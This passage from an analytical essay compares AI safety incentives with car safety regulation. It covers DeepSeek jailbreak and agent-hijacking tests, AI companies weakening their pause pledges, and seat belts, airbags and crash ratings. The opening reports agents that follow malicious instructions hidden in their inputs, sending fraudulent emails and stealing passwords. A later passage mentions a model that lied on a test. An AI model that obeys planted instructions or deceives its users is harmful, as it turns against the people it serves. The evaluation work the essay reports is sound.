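Security researchers found serious problems almost immediately. Wiz, a cloud security company, discovered that DeepSeek had left a database containing users' chat histories open to the internet. Researchers at the network equipment company Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tested R1 with 50 harmful requests, rephrased to get around its safeguards, and R1 answered all of them. Meta's Llama 3.1 did almost as badly, failing 96 percent of the time. But an early version of OpenAI's o1 failed only 26 percent of the time, so R1's weakness was avoidable.

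In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main body for testing AI models, published a larger evaluation. It found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common method of evading safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents using the DeepSeek model were also on average 12 times as likely as agents using leading American models to obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working on. In simulations, some of the hijacked DeepSeek agents sent fraudulent emails or stole their users' passwords.

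When a model helps a criminal, other people are harmed, so the criminal has no reason to choose a safer model. But a hijacked agent harms its own user, so a well-informed business should be willing to pay to avoid it. CAISI's tests gave businesses some of the information they needed, although CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which promotes American AI.

CAISI also reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models from model-sharing sites had grown by nearly 1,000 percent since January 2025, so people had continued to adopt the models after the first security reports. But the starting point was low because R1 had only just come out in January, and one download can serve a single hobbyist or a company with thousands of users. The figure also doesn't measure how customers responded to CAISI's own findings, because CAISI published both together.

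Many governments acted against DeepSeek well before CAISI's evaluation. At the end of January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. Taiwan and Australia barred the app from government systems soon afterwards, and South Korea suspended new downloads for about two months. These governments were mainly concerned about privacy and data being sent to China. Their bans lost DeepSeek some users but gave it little reason to make its models refuse dangerous requests.

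The bans also had limited reach because anyone could run R1 themselves. By the end of January 2025, Microsoft and Amazon were offering it on their own cloud services, so customers could use it without sending data to DeepSeek. This avoided the privacy problem but made the model no harder to misuse.

DeepSeek's use varies greatly by country. Microsoft, which competes with it, estimated in January 2026 that DeepSeek had 89 percent of the market in China and 43 percent in Russia, and that it was much more popular in Africa than in most other regions. American companies restrict or don't offer their services in China and Russia. DeepSeek is also free, which matters most where people can't afford a subscription. Many of its users therefore had few alternatives, so their choice doesn't show that they would ignore safety if they had more options.

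### What share prices can add

An event study could separate the effect of a failure from that of later product launches, because it looks at share prices over a day or a few days instead of a whole quarter. Researchers have used the method to measure what crashes cost airlines. OpenAI and DeepSeek have no traded shares, and SpaceX listed only after both Grok scandals, so the method cannot directly measure what these companies' failures cost.

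Alphabet, Google's parent company, is a rough example of how investors can react to an AI failure. Its shares fell by nearly 8 percent on 8 February 2023, after people noticed that its chatbot Bard had made a factual mistake about a telescope in an advertisement. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by about 1 percent that day. If Alphabet normally moved in step with the market, its abnormal return was close to −7 percent, a loss of well over $80 billion. But Microsoft had presented a rival AI search engine the day before, and Google held a disappointing presentation of its own that morning, so investors were probably worried that Google was falling behind its competitors in building a useful product, not that Bard might harm anyone.

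DeepSeek's rise caused a much larger movement in share prices. On 27 January 2025, shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, fell by 17 percent, cutting its value by almost $600 billion. Investors feared that cheaper, more efficient models like DeepSeek's would reduce demand for chips, so the fall is not evidence of what they thought of DeepSeek's safety.

News about OpenAI can move other companies' shares as well. When OpenAI's lower revenue figure became public on 8 October 2026, two large funds that hold chip shares fell 2 to 3 percent, according to Asianet Newsable. Microsoft and Oracle, which do a lot of business with OpenAI, also fell. Researchers could examine the same shares around 21 July, when OpenAI acknowledged its part in the Hugging Face break-in. A small change would be hard to interpret because Microsoft earns most of its money elsewhere, so even a large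 loss for OpenAI might barely affect its share price.

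## Pledges to pause development, and how four companies weakened them

Well before the pauses of 2026, the largest AI companies had pledged in writing to stop developing or releasing a model if its safeguards were inadequate. Keeping such a pledge can be expensive when rivals carry on, so the history of these pledges is fairly direct evidence of how competition affects safety commitments. According to Axios, the AI Safety Index's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped such commitments, and described this as "moving the goalposts".

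All four had also signed the same pledge at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below those thresholds. The pledge made no explicit exception for a company whose rivals were less careful.

### Anthropic's promise of 2023

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September of that year. Anthropic based the policy's safety levels on those used in laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Its models at the time were at level 2. Level 3 would cover models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and act on their own. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability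 to meet the safety requirements for their level.

Under the policy, Anthropic would also test a model after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, a measure that counts better training methods as well as more hardware, so that it would notice the danger in time. The tests were supposed to give a warning while the model was still a sixfold increase away from the dangerous level. In the worst case, a model would fall just short of triggering the warning at one test, and its effective computing power would then grow fourfold before the next. That would leave it a 1.5-fold increase (6/4) away from the dangerous level.

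Anticipating commercial pressure, Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, during which customers would keep the models they already had. It added in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous too. The main exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe through reckless AI development. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government, said the company was adopting the policy "unilaterally" and called the pause commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

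Anthropic started to loosen the details of its pledge a year later. In October 2024 it extended the maximum interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the sixfold buffer. In its public log of such changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that it had finished one round of tests three days late. It also admits that in one area it had not designed its tests to establish the buffer, because its techniques couldn't predict capabilities that precisely. The October version also added a footnote under which Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if another company passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones.

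In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers that its level 3 security had to withstand, leaving out sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released its first model under the level 3 rules. Anthropic said the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people getting around a model's safeguards, which didn't require stealing the model. The timing looks convenient, but the explanation is plausible. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the company's public pledge not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection.

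### What Anthropic promises now

Anthropic replaced the pledge on 24 February 2026. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company attributed the change to "a collective action problem". It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund called version 3.0 the policy's most significant update yet.

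Anthropic's new promises to delay depend on its competitors. The table lists the promises in version 3.4 of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All close competitors have strong safeguards | Delay until its own are at least as good |
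| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A close competitor lacks strong safeguards | No commitment to delay |

The last row, which follows from the others, describes the kind of race that worries people most. Anthropic's two promises to delay also apply only if it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, so it is free to continue when it doesn't know how careful they are.

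Both promises to delay cover only "highly capable" models. A model is highly capable if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably doubled the overall pace of AI progress. In July, Anthropic clarified that the second test measures the actual pace. If AI tools doubled the speed of research while a chip shortage halved it, the model would not meet that test, because progress would be no faster than before.

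Some commitments remain unconditional. Anthropic says that, whatever its rivals do, it will keep the safeguards meant to stop its models from helping people with basic scientific training make biological or chemical weapons. It must also publish regular reports on the risks of its models and have outside experts review some of those reports. In April it added a statement that it may still pause in situations the policy doesn't cover. The six-week delay it announced in November 2026 seems to have been such a decision. The delay shows that Anthropic will sometimes do more than it has promised, but customers and rivals can't count on it to do so again.

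### OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals

OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in December 2023. The framework allowed OpenAI to release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and to continue developing a model only if that risk was high or lower. OpenAI would therefore have to pause development of any model whose risk remained critical.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced these risk scores with two levels of capability. A model with High capability makes existing ways of causing severe harm significantly easier, and one with Critical capability creates unprecedented ways. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI may release a High model once its safeguards are sufficient. For a Critical model, it must halt development until it has specified safeguards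 and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

The new version also let OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a rival released a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm this rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI presented the clause as a response to "shifts in the frontier landscape". Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework singled out this clause.

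These conditions are stricter than the critics' summary suggests, but they would still let OpenAI weaken its safeguards considerably. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95 percent of attempts at misuse and a rival's stopped 40 percent, OpenAI could lower its figure to 41 percent and still be more protective than the rival. It would also have to show that overall risk had barely changed, but it could argue that criminals would use the rival's model anyway. Anthropic's 2023 footnote ruled out this reasoning because each company could use it to excuse itself by pointing to another.

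OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced any adjustment under the clause. But rivals' models can influence its decisions without one, because its internal safety group considers the baseline risk from other companies' releases, among other factors, when judging whether safeguards are sufficient.

The framework has already caused one dispute over its meaning. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with High capability in cybersecurity. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, argues that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only to models that could also act on their own over long periods. The table of requirements supports Gallagher's reading, since it requires such safeguards for large-scale internal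 use of any model with High cyber capability. But the description of the risk beside it mentions long-range autonomy, so OpenAI's reading has some basis. No outside body could settle the question before the release.

OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, much of which dated back to 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The April 2025 version said OpenAI expected to update the document before any of its models became Critical. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* declared GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity and referred readers to that same version. OpenAI had paused some of its work on Astra in the meantime and described the stronger safeguards it would require. It therefore took the Critical level seriously, but it seems to have reached it before finishing the rules for it.

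### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In it, the company pledged to act if a model reached a warning level before the right protections were ready. It would either pause further deployment or development, or take additional measures to keep the model from becoming dangerous without those protections. This pledge was weaker than Anthropic's from the start, because pausing was only one of the options.

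In February 2025, Google DeepMind added that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. It reasoned that some protections do little for society unless all the relevant companies apply them. For example, Google DeepMind's stronger security prevents fewer attacks if thieves can steal an equally capable model from a careless company. The argument is weaker for other dangers, because a company that stops its own model from escaping its control prevents an accident whatever other companies do.

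Gallagher also questions how Google applied its rules. On 12 February 2026 it released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3, which scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. Google's framework requires new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. A spokesperson first said that the evaluations of the older model applied, and later that Google had carried out additional ones. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, and Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think had been running on this new model from the start.

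Meta published its first framework in February 2025, as the Seoul pledge required. It promised to stop developing a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack, such as the release of a biological weapon, if it could not reduce the risk. It also promised not to release a model that made such an attack significantly easier. It would protect a dangerous model from theft only as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. The Safety Index's reviewers counted Meta among the four companies that had since weakened or dropped their pause commitments. Axios does not report the new wording or Meta's reasons, so there is little evidence about whether competition caused the change.

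### Computing power, testing time and late reports

Other promises would have required companies to give up resources rather than pause development. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning AI systems much smarter than people, spread over four years. This was a fixed amount, so its share of OpenAI's computing power would shrink as the company acquired more. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023, the research team would receive 20 in total, or an average of 5 a year. In a later year when the company used 1,000 units, those 5 would be 0.5 percent of the total.

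Press reports in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, said that it had never received the promised amount and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team the same month, after both of its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, said publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to products. More than three of the pledge's four years remained, so OpenAI could in principle still have supplied the full amount to other alignment researchers, but it doesn't appear to have published figures showing whether it did.

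The Decoder mentioned reports in April 2025 that OpenAI had also greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Testers had six months with GPT-4 but sometimes only days with newer models, according to people who spoke to reporters. One of them said that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. According to OpenAI's framework, the company now releases models more often and relies more on automated tests, with slower expert investigations as a supplement. Automated tests can save time, but they are less likely than experts to find a danger that nobody thought to write a test for.

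Some models came out before their safety reports, or without one. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety documentation about three weeks later, explaining that the first release had been experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Users bore any risk in the meantime. Both companies gained from releasing early, although neither said that competition was the reason.

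### Promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven companies, including all four discussed here, made voluntary commitments to the White House. Nine more joined later. The companies promised, among other things, to have internal and external experts test their models before release, to protect unreleased model weights from theft, to help users recognise AI-generated content and to report publicly on what their models could do, but they did not promise to pause development.

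In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a detailed rubric to score all 16 companies on the eight commitments, based on what each company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was only a little over 50 percent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 percent. Eleven of them scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54 percent.

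The study measures what companies disclose, which matters most for the result on model weights, because a company may have good security and prefer not to describe it to people who might steal them. But a company has little reason to keep spending on a promise that outsiders can't check, so a low score is a problem even if some of the companies were doing the work.

OpenAI's high score is compatible with its poor record on the 20 percent promise. Most of the White House commitments were vaguer and easier to keep, and a company can do well on them while giving up the promises that would slow it down.

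### Competition and other explanations

Between October 2024 and February 2026, three of the four companies added provisions about their rivals to their policies. Gallagher reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while its competitors were "blazing ahead". Two years earlier, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted that companies would discard policies like Anthropic's once the policies became inconvenient, because the investors funding expensive training would not tolerate a long delay.

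The companies also learned more about the risks. In 2024 Anthropic decided that a model reaching its original threshold for self-copying didn't need level 3 protection after all. If learning were the main cause of the revisions, we would expect some to be stricter and others looser, which is roughly what happened with the technical details. Anthropic added thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, and in 2026 it gave the trust that elects most of its directors more say over outside reviews. But better knowledge of the risks doesn't explain why a pause should depend on whether a competitor is careful.

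A more serious alternative explanation is that the thresholds were unworkable. Two weeks before it replaced its pledge, Anthropic said it was becoming harder to rule out that its latest model had crossed a threshold for automating research, and that the decision relied on more subjective judgement than it would like. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and helped design the original policy, said the old rules had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, though he doesn't think this led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements.

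His account also shows why the explanations are hard to separate. A vague threshold would put little pressure on a company that would lose little by pausing, and competition makes companies lose more. A precise threshold doesn't solve the problem if the company decides when it applies. In August 2025 xAI said it would not release a model that lied more than half the time on a particular test. A week later it released one that lied 71.9 percent of the time, explaining that the model was meant for coding.

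President Trump took office in January 2025 and soon revoked his predecessor's main order on AI safety. Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's clauses followed within three months. But Anthropic's footnote about competitors dates from before the election, so the change of US government can't have been the original cause of the weakened pledges. It may have made the problem worse, because companies could no longer expect rules that would have held their rivals to the same standard.

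Anthropic's new policy also coincided with its dispute with the Pentagon, but there the company refused to give way. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reports that OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks within hours of the government's move against Anthropic. Evidently, a rival can very quickly replace a company that refuses on principle. Meanwhile, Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts, so the refusal also won it some customers.

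Competition is probably the main reason for the clauses about rivals, since they make little sense without it. We can't tell from this whether the companies feared for the public or for their profits. Anthropic's present commitments fit both motives. It promises to delay when it is ahead or when everyone else is careful, which is when a delay would do the most good by its own account of the risks, and also when it would lose the fewest customers. In a lawsuit filed in November 2026, California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI has a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has ruled on this yet.

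### Whether a lone pause would help

The companies' best defence is that one company pausing alone could make the world less safe. Suppose the most careful of three companies stops development for a year. Its rivals take its customers, hire its researchers and reach dangerous capabilities almost as soon as they would have without the pause. When the careful company resumes, it has less money for safety research and less influence on industry practices and governments.

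This is possible, but it depends on how rivals respond. In Gan's model of the race, rivals slow down somewhat when one company does, so its restraint reduces the danger. A complete stop might work less well than the slowdown Gan studied. The defence also assumes that the company makes others safer by staying at the frontier. That is hard to verify, and every company has a reason to believe it about itself.

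Karnofsky's second defence, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), is that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adhere to similar ones. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause even if others didn't. The 2023 policy did allow revisions, but its emergency exception was much narrower than the present rule. If Anthropic had meant the pledge to depend on what ordinary competitors did, it could have written that in 2023, when it was calling the policy unilateral. People who joined, funded or trusted the company because of the pledge had good reason to take it literally.

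Tegmark responds that the companies helped create the race they now cite as an excuse. He told Axios that they spent years stalling broad regulation when they could have pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. "It's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place," he said. The charge fits Anthropic less well, because it endorsed California's law on frontier AI and its new policy recommends that third parties decide whether developers' safety arguments are good enough.

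Gallagher points out, however, that Anthropic didn't use its Responsible Scaling Policy to comply with that law, which requires companies to publish a safety framework and follow it. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate document that defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic still had its pause pledge at the time, but left it in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it could change without breaking the law. OpenAI has also written a separate framework for its legal duties, and describes its Preparedness Framework as the foundation, which includes practices that go beyond the law. A company may have good reasons to keep a legal document short, since lawyers will read every word.

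## Cars: safety standards, crash ratings and what buyers pay for

Carmakers also relied on voluntary safety measures before the law required any. In the mid-1950s, crashes killed nearly 40,000 Americans a year. Doctors' associations were asking manufacturers to fit seat belts, but the federal government had no standard for protecting the people inside a car. Ford then advertised safety as a reason to buy its cars, as Anthropic has since done with its AI.

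### Ford's 1956 campaign

Ford gave all its 1956 models stronger door latches, a steering wheel that collapsed slowly on impact and a mirror less likely to shed glass. It called this "Lifeguard" design. Optional padding for the dashboard and sun visors cost $16, or $25 with seat belts. Ronan's *Seat Belts* (1979), a study for the US Department of Transportation, reports that Ford raised its advertising budget by 30 percent and set aside a third of it to promote safety.

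Many customers paid for the options. Ford sold 45 percent of its 1956 cars with padding and said that one buyer in seven ordered seat belts, although another count puts belts at 11.2 percent. Only 4 percent of buyers had ordered power steering in its first year, but it cost much more. Robert McNamara, the Ford vice-president behind the campaign, told Congress that Ford suddenly needed 1,000 buckles a day from suppliers used to making 50 a month.

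Ford nevertheless started to play down safety in January 1956, after its rival Chevrolet pulled ahead in sales. Henry Ford II supposedly said that "McNamara is selling safety, but Chevrolet is selling cars" (quoted in Curbside Classic's *1956 Ford Customline*). The industry concluded that safety doesn't sell, but the market shares in Ronan's study only weakly support that.

| Share of US car market | 1955 | 1956 | 1957 |
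|---|---|---|---|
| Ford (without Mercury and Lincoln) | 21.9% | 23.1% | 25.0% |
| Chevrolet | 22.8% | 26.3% | 24.3% |

Ford's share rose in the year of the campaign, so safety advertising didn't drive buyers away in large numbers. Chevrolet's rose more, but the share of its parent company, General Motors (GM), stayed at 50.8 percent, so Chevrolet seems to have taken most of its gain from GM's other brands. Chevrolet had also just restyled its cars, while Ford's had hardly changed. Ford did better still in 1957, when it advertised style and performance, but it had an all-new car that year.

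Safety seems to have appealed strongly to a minority. In a Ford questionnaire, 14 percent of people who bought a 1956 Ford named safety as their main reason. A company can profitably sell such customers optional safety equipment, but making every customer pay for it is a risk. Ford expected to sell 1.5 million cars, and putting five belts in each would have cost more than $37 million.

Ford's campaign also briefly influenced its competitor GM, which had said it would not offer belts but did by late 1955. Ralph Nader, a lawyer who became the industry's best-known critic, later claimed that GM executives had pressed Ford to end the campaign because they thought talk of crashes put people off cars in general. If they were right, a carmaker that advertised safety would have hurt its rivals' sales without necessarily winning their customers.

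Buyers who wanted seat belts couldn't easily tell which ones worked. Consumers Union, a product-testing organisation, tested 39 brands in 1956, and 26 failed, including belts that GM dealers offered as options.

### The 1966 Act and how it works

In *Unsafe at Any Speed*, published in November 1965, Nader accused carmakers of neglecting safety measures they knew about. GM hired private detectives to investigate him, and its president had to apologise at a Senate hearing in 1966. Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act later that year, and the first federal standards took effect in 1968. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is now responsible for them.

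Unlike drug companies, American carmakers don't need NHTSA's approval before they sell a model. Under a system called self-certification, NHTSA writes a standard with a measurable test, such as how much force a roof must withstand, and the manufacturer declares that its cars pass. NHTSA then buys some cars and tests them. If a car fails, or turns out to have a dangerous defect that no standard covers, the manufacturer has to recall it and, since a 1974 amendment, repair it for free.

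Once every car must have seat belts, a rival can't undercut Ford by leaving them out. But carmakers certify their own cars, which works only if the regulator finds out about problems. GM employees knew about a faulty ignition switch for about a decade before the company began recalling 2.6 million cars in 2014. The fault could turn off the engine and disable the airbags, and GM's compensation fund eventually accepted 124 death claims. The most the regulator, NHTSA, could fine GM for reporting the defect late was $35 million, about two hours of its revenue. GM paid far more, $900 million, to settle a criminal case.

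### Lives saved and the behaviour of drivers

Kahane (2015), in *Lives saved by vehicle safety technologies*, estimated for NHTSA that safety technologies saved 613,501 lives in the United States between 1960 and 2012. Seat belts saved 329,715 of them, according to The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (2015). Kahane started with the number of people who died and calculated how many more would have died without the technology. For example, if belts prevent 45 percent of deaths, for every 55 belted people who died, another 45 survived because of their belts.

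NHTSA has since extended its research to 2019. The trade magazine Collision Repair reports that the newer study estimates more than 860,000 lives saved since 1968, with social benefits of $17.3 trillion and costs of roughly $1 trillion. These estimates include technologies that carmakers introduced before a standard required them. Some cars would also have become safer without the law, so the totals probably overstate what regulation alone achieved.

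In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the standards had not reduced road deaths. Drivers in safer cars have less to lose by driving fast, so they may take more risks. Peltzman used figures from before 1966 to predict how many people would have died without the standards, and found that about as many had died with them. He concluded that crashes had become less deadly for occupants but more frequent, which put pedestrians in greater danger.

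Suppose the standards cut an occupant's risk of dying in a crash by 20 percent. If drivers then have 25 percent more crashes, the same number of occupants die as before (0.8 × 1.25 = 1), and 25 percent more pedestrians die. If they have only 5 percent more crashes, occupant deaths fall by 16 percent and pedestrian deaths rise by 5 percent. Peltzman's claim was close to the first case, while a partial offset would be closer to the second.

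Critics objected that his prediction depended heavily on which variables he chose, and that he had counted deaths of motorcyclists, whom the standards didn't protect. Later studies disagreed with each other. A 1995 study found that drivers of cars with airbags drove more aggressively, while a 2003 study found no significant offset when more people wore belts. Liu, Ranjan and Shiller (2020), in *Are Coarse Ratings Fine?*, call the findings of such tests inconsistent.

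A complete offset is hard to reconcile with the fall in deaths per 100 million miles driven, from about 5.5 in 1966 to 1.1 in 2019. But the rate was already falling before 1966, and roads and medical care also improved. NHTSA's estimates can't settle the dispute because they start from the crashes that happened. If safer cars caused extra crashes, NHTSA would count the people who survived them as lives saved.

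### The airbag, from resistance to selling point

Arnould and Grabowski (1981), in *Auto Safety Regulation*, noted that fewer than 20 percent of car occupants wore seat belts, so regulators wanted a device that would work without any action by the driver. Ford's leaders complained to President Nixon in 1971 about the cost of the planned rules. GM put airbags in a test fleet of 1,000 cars in 1973 and then offered them as an option, but sold only about 10,000 in three years.

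The government ordered carmakers to fit either airbags or automatic seat belts, starting with the 1982 model year. The Reagan administration cancelled the order in 1981, insurers sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the administration had not properly justified its decision. A new rule took effect in stages, starting with the 1987 model year. Automatic belts were the cheaper way to comply, but Chrysler made driver airbags standard in its American-built cars for 1990 and advertised them. Its chairman, Lee Iacocca, had lobbied against airbags when he worked at Ford. In 1991 Congress required airbags in all new cars by the 1998 model year.

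In *Automobile Air Bags in the 1990s*, Mannering and Winston (1995) argue that carmakers adopted airbags because buyers were willing to pay for them. Buyers became more willing as they heard from friends and the media about real crashes in which airbags had inflated. Mannering and Winston conclude that the market generally worked efficiently and doubt the value of safety regulation.

Their argument explains why companies chose airbags over automatic belts, but the rule still helped create the market. Suppose an airbag costs $400 and an automatic belt $100. Without a rule, a buyer will choose the airbag only if it is worth at least $400 to him. Once the law requires one of the two, the airbag only has to be worth $300 more to him than the belt. The rule also pushed carmakers to put more of these devices on the road, and people's experience with them made them willing to pay.

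The airbag rules also had a serious flaw, which spread to every manufacturer because the rules were binding. Early airbags had to inflate forcefully enough to protect an adult man who wasn't wearing a belt, and that force was dangerous for children and small adults. Airbags killed nearly 300 people in low-speed crashes between 1990 and 2008, mostly in cars built before regulators allowed gentler designs.

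### Crash ratings and sales

NHTSA started a consumer crash-test programme in 1978. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by insurers, started its own in 1995. Insurers cover many crash losses, so they had a reason to fund tests that no single buyer could afford.

The institute's early evidence that ratings affect sales was weak. In 2013 the Subaru Forester did well in a difficult new test and the Jeep Patriot did badly. For *Effects of small overlap frontal crash test results on vehicle sales*, Cicchino (2013) surveyed managers at 275 dealerships for each brand. Forester sales had risen 14 percent and Patriot sales had fallen 2 percent, according to IIHS's *Subaru, Volvo dealers report sales boost from good crash test ratings*. The institute's president said "Safety sells," but dealers also reported an 11 percent rise in sales for Subaru as a whole, and the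 company had recently launched a redesigned Forester.

Duong and Scott (2025), in *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?*, used a better method. The institute changes the requirements for its Top Safety Pick award in most years. In 2018, for example, a car needed an acceptable result in a test that had not counted in 2017. A car's award can therefore change even if its test results don't, which lets researchers separate the effect of the award from that of the car's quality. In Texas registrations from 2014 to 2019, the award raised a model's sales by about 11 percent. Some of this increase may come from advertising, since manufacturers and dealers promote the winners, but the extra sales still reward a company for passing the tests.

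Buyers might reward safety more if ratings were more precise. Most cars get four or five stars from NHTSA, while the detailed measurements are in technical reports that few people read. Liu and colleagues simulated what would happen if buyers saw a precise risk score instead. They found that buyers would choose safer cars and deaths would fall by 7.4 percent, or about 1,850 a year, as long as manufacturers didn't respond by investing much less in safety.

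### Crash ratings and design

Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026), in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program*, estimated that design changes made in response to the institute's tests saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024. For each test and year, their formula is

lives saved = *D* × *E* × (*g* − *g*₀) / (1 − *E* × *g*),

where *D* is the number of deaths, *E* is the fraction by which a good rating reduces the death rate, and *g* and *g*₀ are the shares of rated cars on the road with a good rating in that year and at the start. In the side-impact test, *E* was 0.47 for people wearing belts. If the share of good cars rose from 10 to 90 percent and 1,000 belted people died, about 650 others would have survived because of the better designs.

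The institute is evaluating its own programme, and the formula assumes that the share of cars with good ratings wouldn't have risen without it. The researchers tried to exclude the effect of federal rules by comparing only cars that already had certain features, such as airbags. They did not adjust for driver age or car weight, although most of their results are close to those of earlier studies that did. The true number could be much lower, but it is unlikely to be zero, because good ratings sometimes required more than the law did. For example, the 2009 federal standard requires the roofs of most cars to withstand three times the car's weight, while a good rating required four times.

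Manufacturers also learned to design for the test. In 2012 the institute introduced a crash test in which only the driver's side of the front hits a barrier. Four years later it tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had good ratings for the driver's side, and only one did equally well. It added a passenger-side test in 2017. The AI Safety Index's grades for published policies carry a similar risk that companies will improve only what is graded.

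A test can also reward protection in an uncommon kind of crash. NHTSA's frontal test takes place at 35 miles per hour, but about 98 percent of American frontal crashes happen at lower speeds, according to *A Market Systems Analysis of the U.S. Sport Utility Vehicle Market*. A structure stiff enough to do well in the test may not be the best at protecting people in these slower crashes.

### People outside the car

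Car buyers seem to pay for safety when they can see it, but they don't always need a public rating to do so. Ford's customers bought padding without one, and airbag buyers learned from other people's crashes. Other people do need the law to protect them from heavy cars, but the case of pedestrians is more complicated.

A heavier car protects its occupants but endangers people in other cars. Duong and Scott estimate that an extra 1,000 pounds in one car raises the risk of a death in the other by 31 percent, compared with 47 percent in earlier research. Each buyer has a reason to choose a heavier car as other people's cars get heavier, even though everyone might be safer if all cars were lighter.

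More informative crash ratings could endanger other people on the road by encouraging buyers to choose heavier cars. Frontal crash ratings compare only cars of similar weight, so they don't reflect the extra protection a heavy car gives its occupants in a collision with a light one. Duong and Scott calculated what would happen if ratings included this advantage. For every 100 pounds added to the average car on the road, buyers would choose a car about 7 pounds heavier, and the immediate cost of the additional deaths could reach $215 million.

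The European Union began to require a minimum level of pedestrian protection in new car models in 2005, while the United States still had no such design standard when NHTSA proposed one in 2024. GAO's *Vehicle Safety*, a 2005 review by the auditors who work for Congress, described pedestrian tests in the European, Australian and Japanese rating programmes. The American government's programme tested only frontal crashes, side crashes and rollovers. American pedestrian deaths rose from about 4,100 in 2009 to more than 7,500 in 2022. Taller vehicles are only one of several likely causes. The IIHS found that vehicles with hoods more than 40 inches high were about 45 percent more likely to kill a pedestrian they hit than those with low, sloping hoods.

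Europe's crash ratings, as well as its rules, helped pedestrians. Euro NCAP, the main European rating programme, has tested pedestrian protection since 1997, but at first it published the result as a separate score, and many manufacturers did little to improve their scores. Since 2009 a car has needed a reasonable pedestrian score to get five stars overall. A German study of real accidents found that pedestrians hit by cars with high pedestrian scores were 35 percent less likely to die than those hit by cars with low scores.

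The IIHS did something similar in 2020, when it began requiring automatic pedestrian braking for its Top Safety Pick award. It later found that such systems reduced pedestrian crashes by 27 percent, though they made no difference on dark roads without street lights. NHTSA did not adopt a rule requiring the technology until 2024, and carmakers have until 2029 to comply.

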